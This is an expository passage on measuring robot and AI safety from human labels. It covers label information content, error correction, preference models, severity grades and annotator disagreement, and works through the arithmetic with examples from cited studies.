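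*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far a policy is from its safety limit. The method, designed mainly for language models, has many people judge the same output and converts the share of "safe" answers into a distance from the limit. The curve relating that share to the distance must be known, and the starting policy must be safe by some margin. Under these conditions, every policy tried during training stays within the limit with high probability, including the slightly altered versions used to find improvements.

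This takes a very large number of answers. The main term in the theoretical bound grows with 1/ε⁸, so halving the permitted error multiplies that term by 256. The limit applies only to a policy's average behaviour, so individual outputs can still be harmful. In experiments on a synthetic problem and a language-model task, the method always stayed within its limits. An existing method repeatedly exceeded them but came closer to the best possible reward.

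### How much one label reveals

Information theory gives an upper limit on what a label can reveal. If a share p of clips is unsafe, the average label carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. A label carries 1 bit when half the clips are unsafe, 0.77 bits at the 22.5 per cent of the drone flights at the gate, and about 0.08 bits when 1 per cent are unsafe. At 1 per cent, a team needs about 12 labels to get as much information as one label gives at 50 per cent. Nearly all these labels confirm what the team already expected. An "unsafe" verdict carries 6.6 bits when it comes, while a "safe" one carries about 0.01.

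Labelling errors remove a larger share of a label's information when unsafe clips are rare. If the labeller is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a label carries about 0.53 bits when half the clips are unsafe, but only 0.025 bits when 1 per cent are. Compared with an error-free label, that is a loss of about half in the first case and 70 per cent in the second.

A team can learn more from each label by choosing which clips to show. Suppose it knows that a guest's limit is somewhere between 0.6 and 1.8 metres. With bisection, it shows the guest a clip of the robot passing at 1.2 metres, then one at the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so seven labels narrow it to less than a centimetre.

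With n clips at random distances in the same range, the gap between the nearest clips on either side of the limit averages about 2.4/n metres. Narrowing that gap to a centimetre takes about 240 labels, and narrowing it to a millimetre takes about 2,400, compared with 11 for bisection. The difference is even larger if most recordings show passes well outside the range. However, bisection requires a clip at each chosen distance, so the team needs a simulator or a large collection of unlabelled recordings.

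Labelling errors do more harm in bisection. If the guest's limit is 0.8 metres but the first answer is wrongly "unsafe", the search moves above 1.2 metres. Correct answers then lead it back towards 1.2 metres, so it ends about 40 centimetres from the true limit, with no sign of the error. If each answer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, all seven will be right only 48 per cent of the time.

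Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises this to 94 per cent, with 35 labels in total. This works only if the errors are independent, but a guest who remembers the clip may repeat the first answer. Real guests are also least certain near their limit, where most of the bisection questions fall.

With 240 random clips, a wrong label usually conflicts with the labels around it, so it tends to move the limit that best fits all the labels by no more than a centimetre or two. If the guest answers at random over a range of 20 centimetres, though, there is no sharp limit for either method to find.

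### When the labeller finds nothing

Suppose a team labels 200 randomly chosen clips and finds none unsafe. If the true unsafe rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which equals 5 per cent when p is about 1.5 per cent. The result therefore rules out rates above about 1.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones. For a larger sample of n clips, the limit is about 3/n, so a team needs about 3,000 clips with no unsafe verdicts to rule out a rate above 0.1 per cent.

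*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) offers similar guarantees, which hold with a chosen level of confidence and exclude a chosen share of situations. Neither approach can show from a finite sample that a robot is never unsafe.

The 1.5 per cent limit also assumes that the clips represent the conditions in which the robot will work and that the labeller misses nothing. If the labeller misses 30 per cent of unsafe clips, the limit rises to 2.1 per cent. If the miss rate is unknown, there is no limit, because a labeller that never flags anything would give the same result for any robot. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about AI judges that check AI agents handling transactions. If a judge that misses a lot reports a rate of 0 per cent, nobody can put a limit on the true rate without independent human labels.

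### Correcting the observed rate

False alarms can push the share of clips flagged as unsafe far above the share that really are unsafe. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 clips are unsafe, and the labeller catches 95 per cent of these but also flags 3 per cent of the safe ones. That gives 95 correct flags and 297 false ones. The labeller flags 3.9 per cent of the clips, almost four times the true rate, and only about 24 per cent of the flags are right.

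If the error rates are known, the team can work backwards to the true rate. Let π be the true unsafe rate, s the share of unsafe clips that the labeller flags and f the share of safe clips that the labeller flags. The observed rate q is then:

q = sπ + f(1 − π)

Solving for π gives:

π = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, (0.0392 − 0.03) / (0.95 − 0.03) = 0.01, which is the true rate. Statisticians call this calculation the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper.

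The correction needs known error rates because q, a single number, depends on three unknowns. An observed rate of 3.92 per cent could also come from a perfect labeller and a robot that is unsafe 3.92 per cent of the time, or from a labeller with a 3.92 per cent false-alarm rate and a robot that is never unsafe.

Small mistakes in f matter most when danger is rare. If the team thinks f is 3.5 per cent when it is really 3, the formula estimates the true rate at 0.46 per cent, and if it thinks f is 4 per cent, the estimate falls below zero. If it instead thinks s is 85 per cent when it is really 95, the estimate is still close, at 1.12 per cent. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, found the same pattern when they worked out how labelling errors affect estimates of harmful content on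 Pinterest. If 0.1 per cent of content breaks the rules and the AI labeller wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, about half its flags are wrong.

Estimating a false-alarm rate (f) of 3 per cent to within half a percentage point takes about 4,500 safe clips with trusted labels. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction also becomes unstable when s and f are close together. If a labeller flags 50 per cent of unsafe clips and 40 per cent of safe ones, an error of one percentage point in q moves the corrected rate by ten points.

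Error rates can differ between policies, so a team should follow Dobi and colleagues' advice and measure them on clips sampled the same way as the clips it wants to score. Otherwise, the clips with trusted labels might be easier than the rest.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the overall rate without estimating s and f. Suppose an AI judge flags 3.9 per cent of a large set of clips. On a random sample that people also labelled, the judge flags 4.0 per cent and the people flag 1.1 per cent. The judge's rate is 2.9 percentage points too high on the sample, so the team subtracts 2.9 from 3.9 and gets a corrected rate of 1.0 per cent.

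Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that this method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. They also studied a tuned version that gives a poor judge less weight. The table applies their formulas to a judge with the error rates above, a true rate of 1 per cent, 10,000 clips that only the judge labelled and 1,000 that people labelled too:

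| Method | Typical error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.62 percentage points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.58 points |
| Human labels only | 0.31 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.28 points |

When danger is this rare, the team would do better to ignore the judge than to use either of the first two methods. Even the tuned version gains little from 10,000 extra AI labels. These comparisons assume that the human labels are correct.

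An AI score can be more useful for deciding which clips people should watch. Dobi and colleagues sample high-risk content more often, then give items that were more likely to be sampled less weight in the estimate. This finds more violations for the same number of labels without biasing the estimate. In their system an AI model does the labelling, but a robotics team could use the same sampling method with human labellers.

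### When the boundary is enough

A monitor may not need most of the information that labels leave out. To warn of danger, it has to detect which situations are unsafe, but not how bad they are or why. In the study by Feldman and colleagues, the labeller's only input was to stop flights, and the alarm still reproduced those judgements on new flights of the same kind.

According to Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity is harmless if every preference that fits the data leads to the same result. For example, Ana and Ben would be equally happy with a robot that stops and waits whenever it is about to come within 0.8 metres, if stopping has almost no downside. The reason for a verdict doesn't matter either, as long as the robot keeps to the kinds of pass the labels cover. If it makes only fast, close passes with soup and slow, distant ones with bread, all 64 rules produce the same warnings.

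But stopping the robot usually has a downside, so the team has to decide how sensitive the alarm should be. An alarm with the error rates above would stop the robot needlessly about three times for every unsafe run it caught. It is worth using only if preventing one unsafe run matters more than avoiding three needless stops. That depends on how bad the violations are, and Ana and Ben would give different answers.

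The boundary between safe and unsafe is also not enough to guide the robot's choice when no option is safe. Suppose a child runs in front of the robot waiter while it is carrying soup. It can brake hard and spill the soup on a guest, or swerve and pass 0.5 metres from another guest. Both options are labelled unsafe, so the robot cannot use the labels to choose between them.

Comparing policies by their unsafe rates also ignores how severe the harm is. If one robot bumps a guest's elbow in 2 per cent of runs and another spills hot soup on someone in 1 per cent, the second has the lower unsafe rate but may do much more harm.

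Training can go wrong in the same way if the safety limit applies to average cost. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) point out that one accident often leads to others, so a few runs can be far worse than the rest. Suppose the average cost must stay below 25. Nine runs cost 10 each and one costs 400, so the true average is 49. A model that gives the bad run a cost of 40 ranks it last and correctly labels it unsafe, but estimates the average at 13, so the robot would treat a dangerous policy as acceptable.

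They address this by training the model to place unsafe runs well above the limit instead of just over it. They prove that this gives more runs a high estimated cost, and in their tests it improved both safety and reward. But the labels for the ten runs would be the same whether the worst run had a cost of 40 or 400, so the labels can't show how far above the limit the model should place that run.

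## Do comparisons or stated reasons reveal more than a yes-or-no verdict?

A restaurant guest might label a robot's behaviour "unsafe" both when it bumps their elbow and when it spills hot soup in their lap, but those labels don't show which the guest thinks is worse. Asking the guest to watch both recordings and pick the one they would rather have happen to them would show this. Many teams now compare robots this way, and some also ask people to give a reason for each choice.

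### From preferences to scores

Researchers usually analyse pairwise preferences with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each policy a score, s, and assumes that the chance of a labeller preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. A lead of one point raises it to 73 per cent, and a lead of two points to 88 per cent.

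Suppose labellers watch 100 pairs of recordings from policies A and B, and prefer A in 75 of them. The odds in favour of A are 3 to 1, so A's score is higher than B's by the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10 points. In another 100 pairs, they prefer B to C 60 times, which puts B ahead of C by 0.41. If we set C's score at 0, B's is 0.41 and A's is about 1.50. The model predicts that labellers would prefer A to C about 82 per cent of the time, although nobody has compared the two.

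A direct comparison may not match that prediction. If labellers prefer A to C in only 70 of 100 pairs, no set of scores fits all three results exactly. The usual solution is to choose the scores that make the whole set of answers most likely, which here are 1.08 for A, 0.22 for B and 0 for C:

| Comparison | Observed preference | Preference predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 70% |
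| A over C | 70% | 75% |
| B over C | 60% | 55% |

Sorting the scores gives the ranking. When the same model is used to train a robot, each step of a recording gets a score, and a clip's score is the sum of its steps' scores.

### Two large comparisons of robots

In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) used preferences to rank seven policies for a robot arm. Evaluators at seven universities chose their own scenes and tasks. For each comparison, they ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which policies they were. They then gave each run a progress score from 0 to 100, said which policy they preferred and explained why in writing. They watched the real robot, so the limits of video don't affect their answers.

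The evaluators made 612 such comparisons. After each one, they also scored the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The policies' average progress scores across all these runs determined the reference ranking. Rankings built from the preferences matched this reference more closely than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. The reference measures progress on the task, so this result doesn't show that preferences rank robots correctly by safety.

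The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions. But if a task is so easy that both policies always succeed, it reveals little about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore added estimates of task difficulty to the model and allowed a policy to be better at some kinds of task than others, which improved the ranking.

In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned real robot videos into simulated scenes and recorded six policies running in them. Online workers with no expertise in robotics watched pairs of recordings side by side, without knowing which policy was which. They had to describe what each robot did before choosing the better one or declaring a tie. To qualify, they had to judge at least eight of ten easy pairs correctly. The researchers collected 8,749 comparisons across 70 scenes and report that requiring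 a written explanation made the answers more accurate.

The ranking excludes ties, so it can make a small difference between policies look large. If workers call 90 of 100 pairs a tie, prefer A in eight and prefer B in two, the model estimates the chance of preferring A at 80 per cent. The estimate would be the same if they had preferred A in 80 pairs and B in 20.

### The better robot may still be unsafe

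Jangir and colleagues note that adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences, because these depend only on the differences between scores. The scores of 1.08, 0.22 and 0 could equally be 101.08, 100.22 and 100. No point on this scale marks where safe behaviour begins, so all three policies could be safe, or none.

A labeller may even prefer a recording of unsafe behaviour to one of safe behaviour. The two guests, Ana and Ben, gave identical safety labels, but Ana is less patient. Given a recording of a 0.7-metre pass and one of a safe route that takes 20 seconds longer, Ana would choose the pass and Ben would choose the longer route. Their choices reveal a difference that their labels don't, but they don't reveal that both guests consider the pass unsafe.

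Deciding whether a robot may enter a restaurant at all requires a yes-or-no verdict, which sets a cut-off for what counts as safe. A comparison, which only ranks behaviours, is more useful when every option is bad, as when a robot waiter must either spill soup on one guest or pass too close to another.

Once a team has ranked its clips from least to most dangerous, it needs only a few verdicts to find where "safe" changes to "unsafe". For 100 clips, seven verdicts are enough if the labeller makes no mistakes. But putting 100 clips in exact order takes at least 525 comparisons, while labelling each one safe or unsafe takes only 100 verdicts, so comparisons are a waste of effort if the team needs only the cut-off.

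The *RoboArena* design includes a separate check of this kind. A specially trained evaluator first runs each new policy in a few scenes, ready to step in if the policy might damage the robot. Only policies that pass go on to the comparisons.

### Safety, speed and neatness in one answer

Atreya and colleagues let evaluators decide for themselves what made one policy better than another. In 11 per cent of comparisons, the evaluator preferred a policy whose progress score was the same as or lower than the other's.

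Evaluators' written reasons describe problems that the scores missed. In one case, both policies completed the task, but one dropped a computer mouse too early and had to pick it up again. In other cases, evaluators objected to sluggish movement, repeated grasping after the job was done, or an object left in an unnatural place. Most of these complaints have little to do with safety. A team that saw only the preferences could not tell whether evaluators disliked a policy because it dropped things or because it was slow.

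*RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that overall preferences can miss harm. Two annotators independently compared 200 pairs of real robot recordings, each showing the same task in the same setting, and agreed on 88 per cent of them. Kappa would be about 0.76 if they had to choose one recording and favoured neither side. But a review of cases where their choices conflicted with the study's own quality score found that they had sometimes overlooked brief harmful events or repeated attempts. They also mentioned speed when explaining their choices.

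That quality score combines separate labels for task completion, progress, harm, retries and whether the robot could still recover from a failure. GPT-6.1 Sol, an AI model, drafted the labels, and people reviewed about half the recordings. The score matched the annotators' preferences 80 per cent of the time.

In another test, a reviewer ranked 10 to 15 recordings for each of three tasks. Among successful runs, the ranking had an average correlation of 0.78 with the number of retries but only 0.27 with the severity of harm. These results come from one person and a small sample, but they suggest that reviewers may penalise clumsiness more than harm. The evaluators in *RoboArena* also seem to have given minor harm little weight. When they considered two successful runs equally good, the runs' quality scores often differed, mostly because of retries and minor harm.

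More specific questions would separate safety from task performance. A labeller could say which robot was safer, and then which did the task better. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* kept the two separate in training, using preferences for task performance and binary labels for safety.

An overall preference is still useful when the team wants to know how people trade safety against speed. Ana's choice of the quicker route is informative because the two recordings differ only in distance and waiting time. If one robot had also hesitated or put the plate down crookedly, her choice would be much harder to interpret.

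### Asking for the reason

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a robot behaves more safely when it learns from people's reasons as well as their preferences, rather than from preferences alone. The test used a car-racing game in which driving on the grass or kerb counted as unsafe. The researchers trained a world model on 600 recorded drives to predict what the game would look like after each action. A person then drove in this simulated game for about five minutes, sometimes going onto the grass on purpose, so the clips showed both good and bad driving.

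One labeller gave the feedback for the main experiments. To give a plain preference, the labeller watched two short clips and chose the better one. To give a preference with reasons, the labeller first said whether each clip was safe, then chose the better one only if both were. The "reason" was therefore a pair of yes-or-no safety verdicts, not a written explanation.

The researchers turned each set of answers into a target for the Bradley–Terry model:

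| Labeller's answers | Target chance of preferring the first clip |
|---|---|
| Only the first clip is safe | 100% |
| Both are safe, and the first is better | 75% |
| Both are safe and equally good | 50% |
| Both are unsafe | 50% |
| Both are safe, and the second is better | 25% |
| Only the second clip is safe | 0% |

A target of 75 per cent corresponds to a lead of 1.10 points. No finite lead can meet a target of 100 per cent, so training keeps raising the safe clip's score relative to the unsafe one's. The car therefore learns to prioritise staying on the road over driving fast.

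This scheme loses some of the information that comparisons can provide. Two unsafe clips get the same target as two equally good safe ones, so the car doesn't learn from the unsafe pair which violation is worse, or that both are unacceptable.

The researchers also tested a method in which the labeller marked single moments as "good" for reaching new track, "unsafe" for touching grass or kerb, or "neutral". The table shows how much time each kind of feedback took:

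| Feedback | Average time per answer | Answers used for the best model | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label for one moment | 1.7 seconds | 2,205 | About 61 minutes |
| Preference | 7.1 seconds | 500 | About 59 minutes |
| Preference, with "equal" allowed | 7.4 seconds | 500 | About 62 minutes |
| Safety verdicts and preference | 7.9 seconds | 500 | About 66 minutes |

Labellers took less than a second longer on average when they answered the safety questions as well as giving a preference. A likely reason is that they could skip the preference question whenever a clip was unsafe.

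After the first 20 minutes of human time, all the preference methods produced cars that drove considerably better than the one trained on single-moment labels for the same amount of time. But preferences alone did not clearly keep the car off the grass. The car trained with safety verdicts spent significantly less time there than the cars trained on either kind of plain preference. It slowed down for bends and covered less track. Each result comes from ten test drives.

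In the single-moment method, the researchers gave 10 points for new track and took away only 1 for touching grass or kerb, so the car had little reason to be careful. A larger penalty might have made it safer, so the result does not show that yes-or-no labels are bad at teaching safety.

The benefit of reasons also depended on how much weight the researchers gave them. When they set the target at 100 per cent for every preference, whatever the reason, the method became effectively the same as plain preferences with ties. Stated reasons help because they allow researchers to put safety first, but the researchers still have to decide how much priority to give it.

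A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars. The labeller now named the most serious hazard in each pair of clips and chose the better clip, taking 9.1 seconds per pair on average. By changing the weight given to each hazard, the researchers could make the car avoid one hazard more carefully and another less carefully. For example, when they gave potholes slightly more weight than grass, the car almost never hit a pothole but drove on the grass more often.

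The weights were harder to set when one hazard affected another. When the researchers reduced the weight on collisions with other cars, the car also hit more potholes, because the collisions pushed it into them.

### Grades of severity

Severity grades record some of what a yes-or-no label leaves out, but people have to agree on the boundaries between grades. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) uses three levels based on measured distance. In one set of recordings, anything closer than 0.35 metres is unsafe and anything from 0.35 to 0.80 metres is potentially unsafe. In another, the limits are 0.5 and 1.2 metres. A robot 0.4 metres from an obstacle is therefore "potentially unsafe" in the first set and "unsafe" in the second.

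When people assign grades by judgement, neighbouring levels are hard to tell apart. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset of images, requests and AI responses, sorts its material into five levels of risk. To check the levels, annotators compared pairs of items and said whether one was riskier. When both items had the same level, annotators judged them equally risky only 67.6 per cent of the time. Most of the remaining ambiguity was between neighbouring levels. The material isn't robot video, but a team could check grades for robot recordings in the same way.

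*GuardianBench* (2026), which pairs pictures of scenes with instructions for a robot, has experts grade the severity and likelihood of harm on separate five-point scales. It labels an instruction unsafe if the product of the two grades is at least 9, and leaves out hazardous instructions that score lower instead of labelling them safe. When annotators graded some of the cases again, kappa for the resulting safety label was 0.83, though leaving out borderline cases may have raised it.

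Multiplying the grades ranks rare disasters below moderate, fairly likely harm. An accident with the highest severity, 5, and the lowest likelihood, 1, scores only 5 and is left out of the data, while one graded 3 on both scores 9 and counts as unsafe. A team that wants to keep rare disasters would need a separate rule.

Some grades combine safety with other qualities, so they have the same weakness as an overall preference. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers graded successful runs as high, medium or low quality. For one task, a medium grade could mean that the robot paused slightly, bumped into a nearby object once, or dropped what it was carrying once.

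The *RoboGrade* score has a similar problem, although it combines separate labels for task completion and harm. A robot that completes a task but causes severe harm scores 3, because it starts at 5 points and loses 2. A robot that puts a remote control in a drawer but fails to close the drawer also scores 3, having completed three of four steps and caused no harm. Navasardyan and colleagues recommend adjusting the penalties for safety-critical uses. Anyone interested in safety can also look at the harm grade on its own.

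Their harm grades have only two levels above "none". Minor harm includes a bump or a dropped object that stays intact and within reach, while severe harm includes damage, a large spill or hitting a person. Human reviewers kept the AI model's harm grade in 82.4 per cent of the 756 recordings that the team had flagged for checking. These recordings were probably harder to grade than average, but the reviewers could see the model's answer, which may have influenced theirs. The figure doesn't measure how often two people would independently choose the same grade.

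AI judges were especially poor at grading severe harm. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 11 models, got over 93 per cent of the harmless recordings right but only 34 per cent of those with severe harm. The test was strict because a judge also had to place each harmful event within about three seconds of the reference time.

Grades can still improve training. In simulation, Navasardyan and colleagues trained one policy on successful runs and another on the runs with the highest quality scores. With about 12,000 time steps of data, the policy trained on successful runs caused harm in 40.1 per cent of test runs, compared with 31.9 per cent for the policy trained on the highest-scoring runs. With about four times as much data, the gap shrank to roughly two percentage points. Software calculated the scores from the simulator's records, so the test doesn't show whether human grades would work as well.

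### Allowing "cannot tell"

A labeller who has to choose between "safe" and "unsafe" will sometimes guess. Offering a third answer avoids this and also makes the remaining labels look more consistent.

In the racing study, a second labeller answered the same 600 questions as the first, and both could skip unclear pairs:

| Type of pair | Both gave the same answer | Both answered, but differently | Only one skipped | Both skipped |
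|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one unsafe clip | 287 | 6 | 32 | – |
| Both clips safe | 75 | 22 | 6 | – |
| Not classified | – | – | – | 172 |

Kazantzidis and colleagues report that the labellers disagreed on about 2 per cent of pairs with an unsafe clip and 23 per cent of other pairs. Those figures exclude the 35 per cent of all pairs that at least one labeller skipped. If a skip by one labeller counts as a disagreement, the rate for pairs with an unsafe clip rises from 2 to 12 per cent.

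The two labellers agreed closely on which pairs to skip, with a kappa of about 0.85. This was partly because the world model had produced visible glitches in some clips, and partly because the instructions said to skip certain situations, such as one car driving onto the grass while the other was leaving it. Labellers of ordinary robot video would have fewer obvious reasons to skip, so they might agree less.

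A labelling form should also separate "cannot tell" from other problems with a recording. Kim and colleagues left 80 runs out of *SafeCasa*. Some were unclear, but others showed more than one kind of unsafe behaviour, so they were clearly unsafe and may have been among the worst. Separate boxes for "cannot tell" and "more than one hazard" would have kept the runs with several hazards in the data.

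In *RoboGrade*, people reviewed recordings if the AI model marked a label as uncertain, or if the labels contradicted each other or the original dataset. These checks flagged about a third of the 2,301 recordings. The team then audited 400 of the rest, and reviewers changed at least one label in 10 per cent of them, so labels could be wrong even when the model expressed no doubt.

None of these studies asked human labellers to rate their confidence. A confidence rating would record both the labeller's verdict and how unsure they were, which matters because unclear clips are often the ones closest to where a labeller draws the line between safe and unsafe. In the racing study, the first labeller marked clips near the edge of the road as unsafe or skipped them, while the second mostly called them safe. The car trained on the second labeller's answers drove close to the edge slightly more often.

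## Whose verdict should count when labellers disagree?

The two labellers in the racing study drew the line between safe and unsafe at different distances from the edge of the road, but a single car can't follow both standards. How a team should handle such a disagreement depends on its cause. The team can correct the label if one labeller overlooked a collision, but when one restaurant guest wants more room than another, neither has made a mistake.

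### Mistakes, unclear instructions and different values

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of disagreement about safety. They studied conversations with AI chatbots, not robot videos, but all three could affect people who label a robot waiter:

| Cause | How it could arise with a robot waiter | Remedy |
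|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in doing the task | A labeller overlooks a bump, or answers "safe" because the food arrived | Better training and quality control |
| Unclear instructions | The instructions say "not too close" but give no distance | Clearer instructions |
| Different values | Two guests see the same pass and understand the question, but one wants more room | Discussion of how to take both views into account |

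Asking people for their reasons is the simplest way to find the cause, but it takes time, and people can't always explain accurately how they decided. Oesterling and colleagues instead worked out each person's rules from their labels. They used 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot. A group of 123 people had labelled the chatbot's replies, and safety experts had provided reference labels.

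An AI model marked which features each conversation contained, such as the chatbot asking a follow-up question. An algorithm then looked for combinations of features that predicted when a given person would answer "unsafe", and for combinations that predicted when the experts would. The researchers examined the combinations that predicted the person's answers but not the experts'.

Some people labelled a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, even though the chatbot replied safely. This was a mistake, because their task was to judge only the reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions didn't clearly cover these cases.

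The researchers compared the majority labels of demographic groups to look for differences in values. In one conversation, the chatbot responded kindly to a user who believed the Earth was flat, then asked about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older people were more likely to accept it. The researchers don't claim that age caused the difference.

Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what people disagree about but not why, so a person still has to decide what caused any unusual rule the algorithm finds. The rules are also approximate. When five AI models labelled another dataset, the method predicted 71 to 83 per cent of each model's labels.

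The causes of disagreement can overlap. Replacing "not too close" with "at least 0.8 metres" makes the instruction clear, but people may then disagree about whether 0.8 metres is the right distance.

A robotics team could check for each cause in turn. It could first show both labellers the clip again with the measured distances and contacts on screen, which should expose most oversights. If they still disagree, the team could give them a precise rule to apply. If they then agree on whether the robot broke the rule but disagree about whether the rule is strict enough, they have different values.

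The instructions should also say whose safety the labeller is judging. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate how harmful they found AI-generated images and how harmful others would find them. People consistently expected others to find the images more harmful than they did themselves. Someone labelling video of a robot waiter might similarly accept a close pass for themselves but not for a frail guest.

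### Majority vote and the Dawid–Skene model

If labellers disagree because some of them made mistakes, a majority vote can correct many of those mistakes. When three labellers are each right 80 per cent of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. But a majority vote gives careless labellers as much weight as careful ones.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. They developed the method for medical records. Applied to robot clips, it works as follows:

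1. Guess the true label of each clip, for example by majority vote.
2. Use these guesses to estimate how often each labeller misses danger or raises a false alarm, and what share of clips is unsafe.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability that each clip is unsafe.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The model can overrule a majority. The next example applies numbers from Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, to a robot clip. Suppose 20 per cent of clips are unsafe, and the model has estimated these rates for three labellers:

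| Labeller | Says "unsafe" when the clip is unsafe | Says "unsafe" when the clip is safe | Verdict on this clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 75% | 40% | Unsafe |
| Dan | 65% | 30% | Unsafe |
| Eva | 90% | 20% | Safe |

For each possible true label, the model multiplies its base rate by the probability of each verdict:

unsafe: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

safe: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

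The probability that the clip is unsafe is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11 per cent, even though two of the three labellers called it unsafe. Eva's verdict counts for more because she rarely misses danger, while Cara and Dan often raise false alarms. The low base rate also reduces the probability, but it would be only 34 per cent even if half of all clips were unsafe.

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the team should flag any clip with more than a one-in-11 chance (about 9 per cent) of being unsafe, so this clip would still count as unsafe.

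The model can also learn from a biased labeller. Suppose someone labels 99 per cent of unsafe clips "unsafe", but also half of the safe ones. An "unsafe" verdict from this person is weak evidence, but a "safe" verdict is 50 times as likely for a safe clip as for an unsafe one.

Neither majority vote nor Dawid–Skene is always better. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares them in two simulated settings. In the first, most labellers answer carelessly, and majority vote does badly while Dawid–Skene can pick out the few experts. In the second, there are two types of item and some labellers are expert in only one, so Dawid–Skene can trust them too much on the other. This could happen if some people labelling robot videos are good at spotting light contacts and others at judging speed.

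The Dawid–Skene model also assumes that labellers make mistakes independently, given the true label, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains. If everyone who watched OpenAI's gripper from the same angle wrongly thought it had grasped the object, the model would treat their agreement as strong evidence that it had.

### When there is no single true label

Dawid–Skene also assumes that every clip has one true label. This is reasonable if the question is whether the robot touched a glass, but not if the answer depends on how much risk each labeller tolerates.

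Suppose five guests label a robot waiter's passes without making any mistakes. Three call a pass unsafe if it is closer than 0.8 metres, and two if it is closer than 1.2 metres. A third of the passes are closer than 0.8 metres, a third are between the two limits, and a third are further away. The model has to class each pass as safe or unsafe, and it fits the labels best by classing the middle third as safe. Its estimate is therefore that the two cautious guests raise false alarms on half of all safe passes. It also gives a pass at 1.0 metre a 100% probability of being safe, although two of the five guests call it unsafe.

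Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, found a similar pattern in real labels for two sets of chatbot conversations, including the 350 that Oesterling and colleagues used. For 98 per cent of those 350, Dawid–Skene gave one answer a probability above 99 per cent. Because it treated differences of opinion as errors, it estimated that people across both sets recognise a safe conversation only 50 to 61 per cent of the time, little better than guessing.

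When Kohli used only ten labels per conversation, the plain share of "unsafe" votes was much closer to the full group's share than the model's answer was. This comparison favours vote shares because the full group's share is the reference, and Kohli notes that it doesn't prove those shares are correct. But if people have different tolerances, the share is worth keeping. If 40 per cent of guests object to a pass at 1.0 metre, the team can see from the share that the distance is disputed, which they couldn't see from a single "safe" label.

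### Comparing two labellers' warning zones

Feldman and colleagues propose a way to check whether two people's stop labels are similar enough to combine. They build a warning zone from each person's stops, then measure what fraction of the other person's stops it covers. If the accepted miss rate is ε, each zone should cover about 1 − ε of the other person's stops. If both do, they can pool the data and build one zone. Otherwise, they can keep the zones separate or warn whenever the robot enters either one.

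In the earlier drift example, a labeller stopped flights at 1.0, 1.2, 1.7 and 2.5 metres. With ε at 40 per cent, these stops gave a zone from 0.5 to 3.0 metres. Suppose a more cautious colleague stops flights at 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 metres. The same method gives a zone from 0.1 to 1.1 metres. The first labeller's zone covers two of the colleague's four stops, and the colleague's zone covers only one of the first labeller's four. Both shares are below 60 per cent, so the check suggests keeping the two labellers' data separate.

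Replaying whole flights would show that the colleague is simply stricter, which checking the stop states alone doesn't show. A drone that gradually drifts to 2.5 metres passes through the colleague's zone on the way, so the colleague's alarm would have caught all four of the first labeller's flights, while the first labeller's alarm would have missed two of the colleague's.

Four stops are also too few for a reliable check. Even with 25 stops each and ε at 10 per cent, two people with identical standards could appear to differ. If coverage varies as it does in split conformal prediction, one person's zone would miss at least six of the other's 25 stops about 5 per cent of the time.

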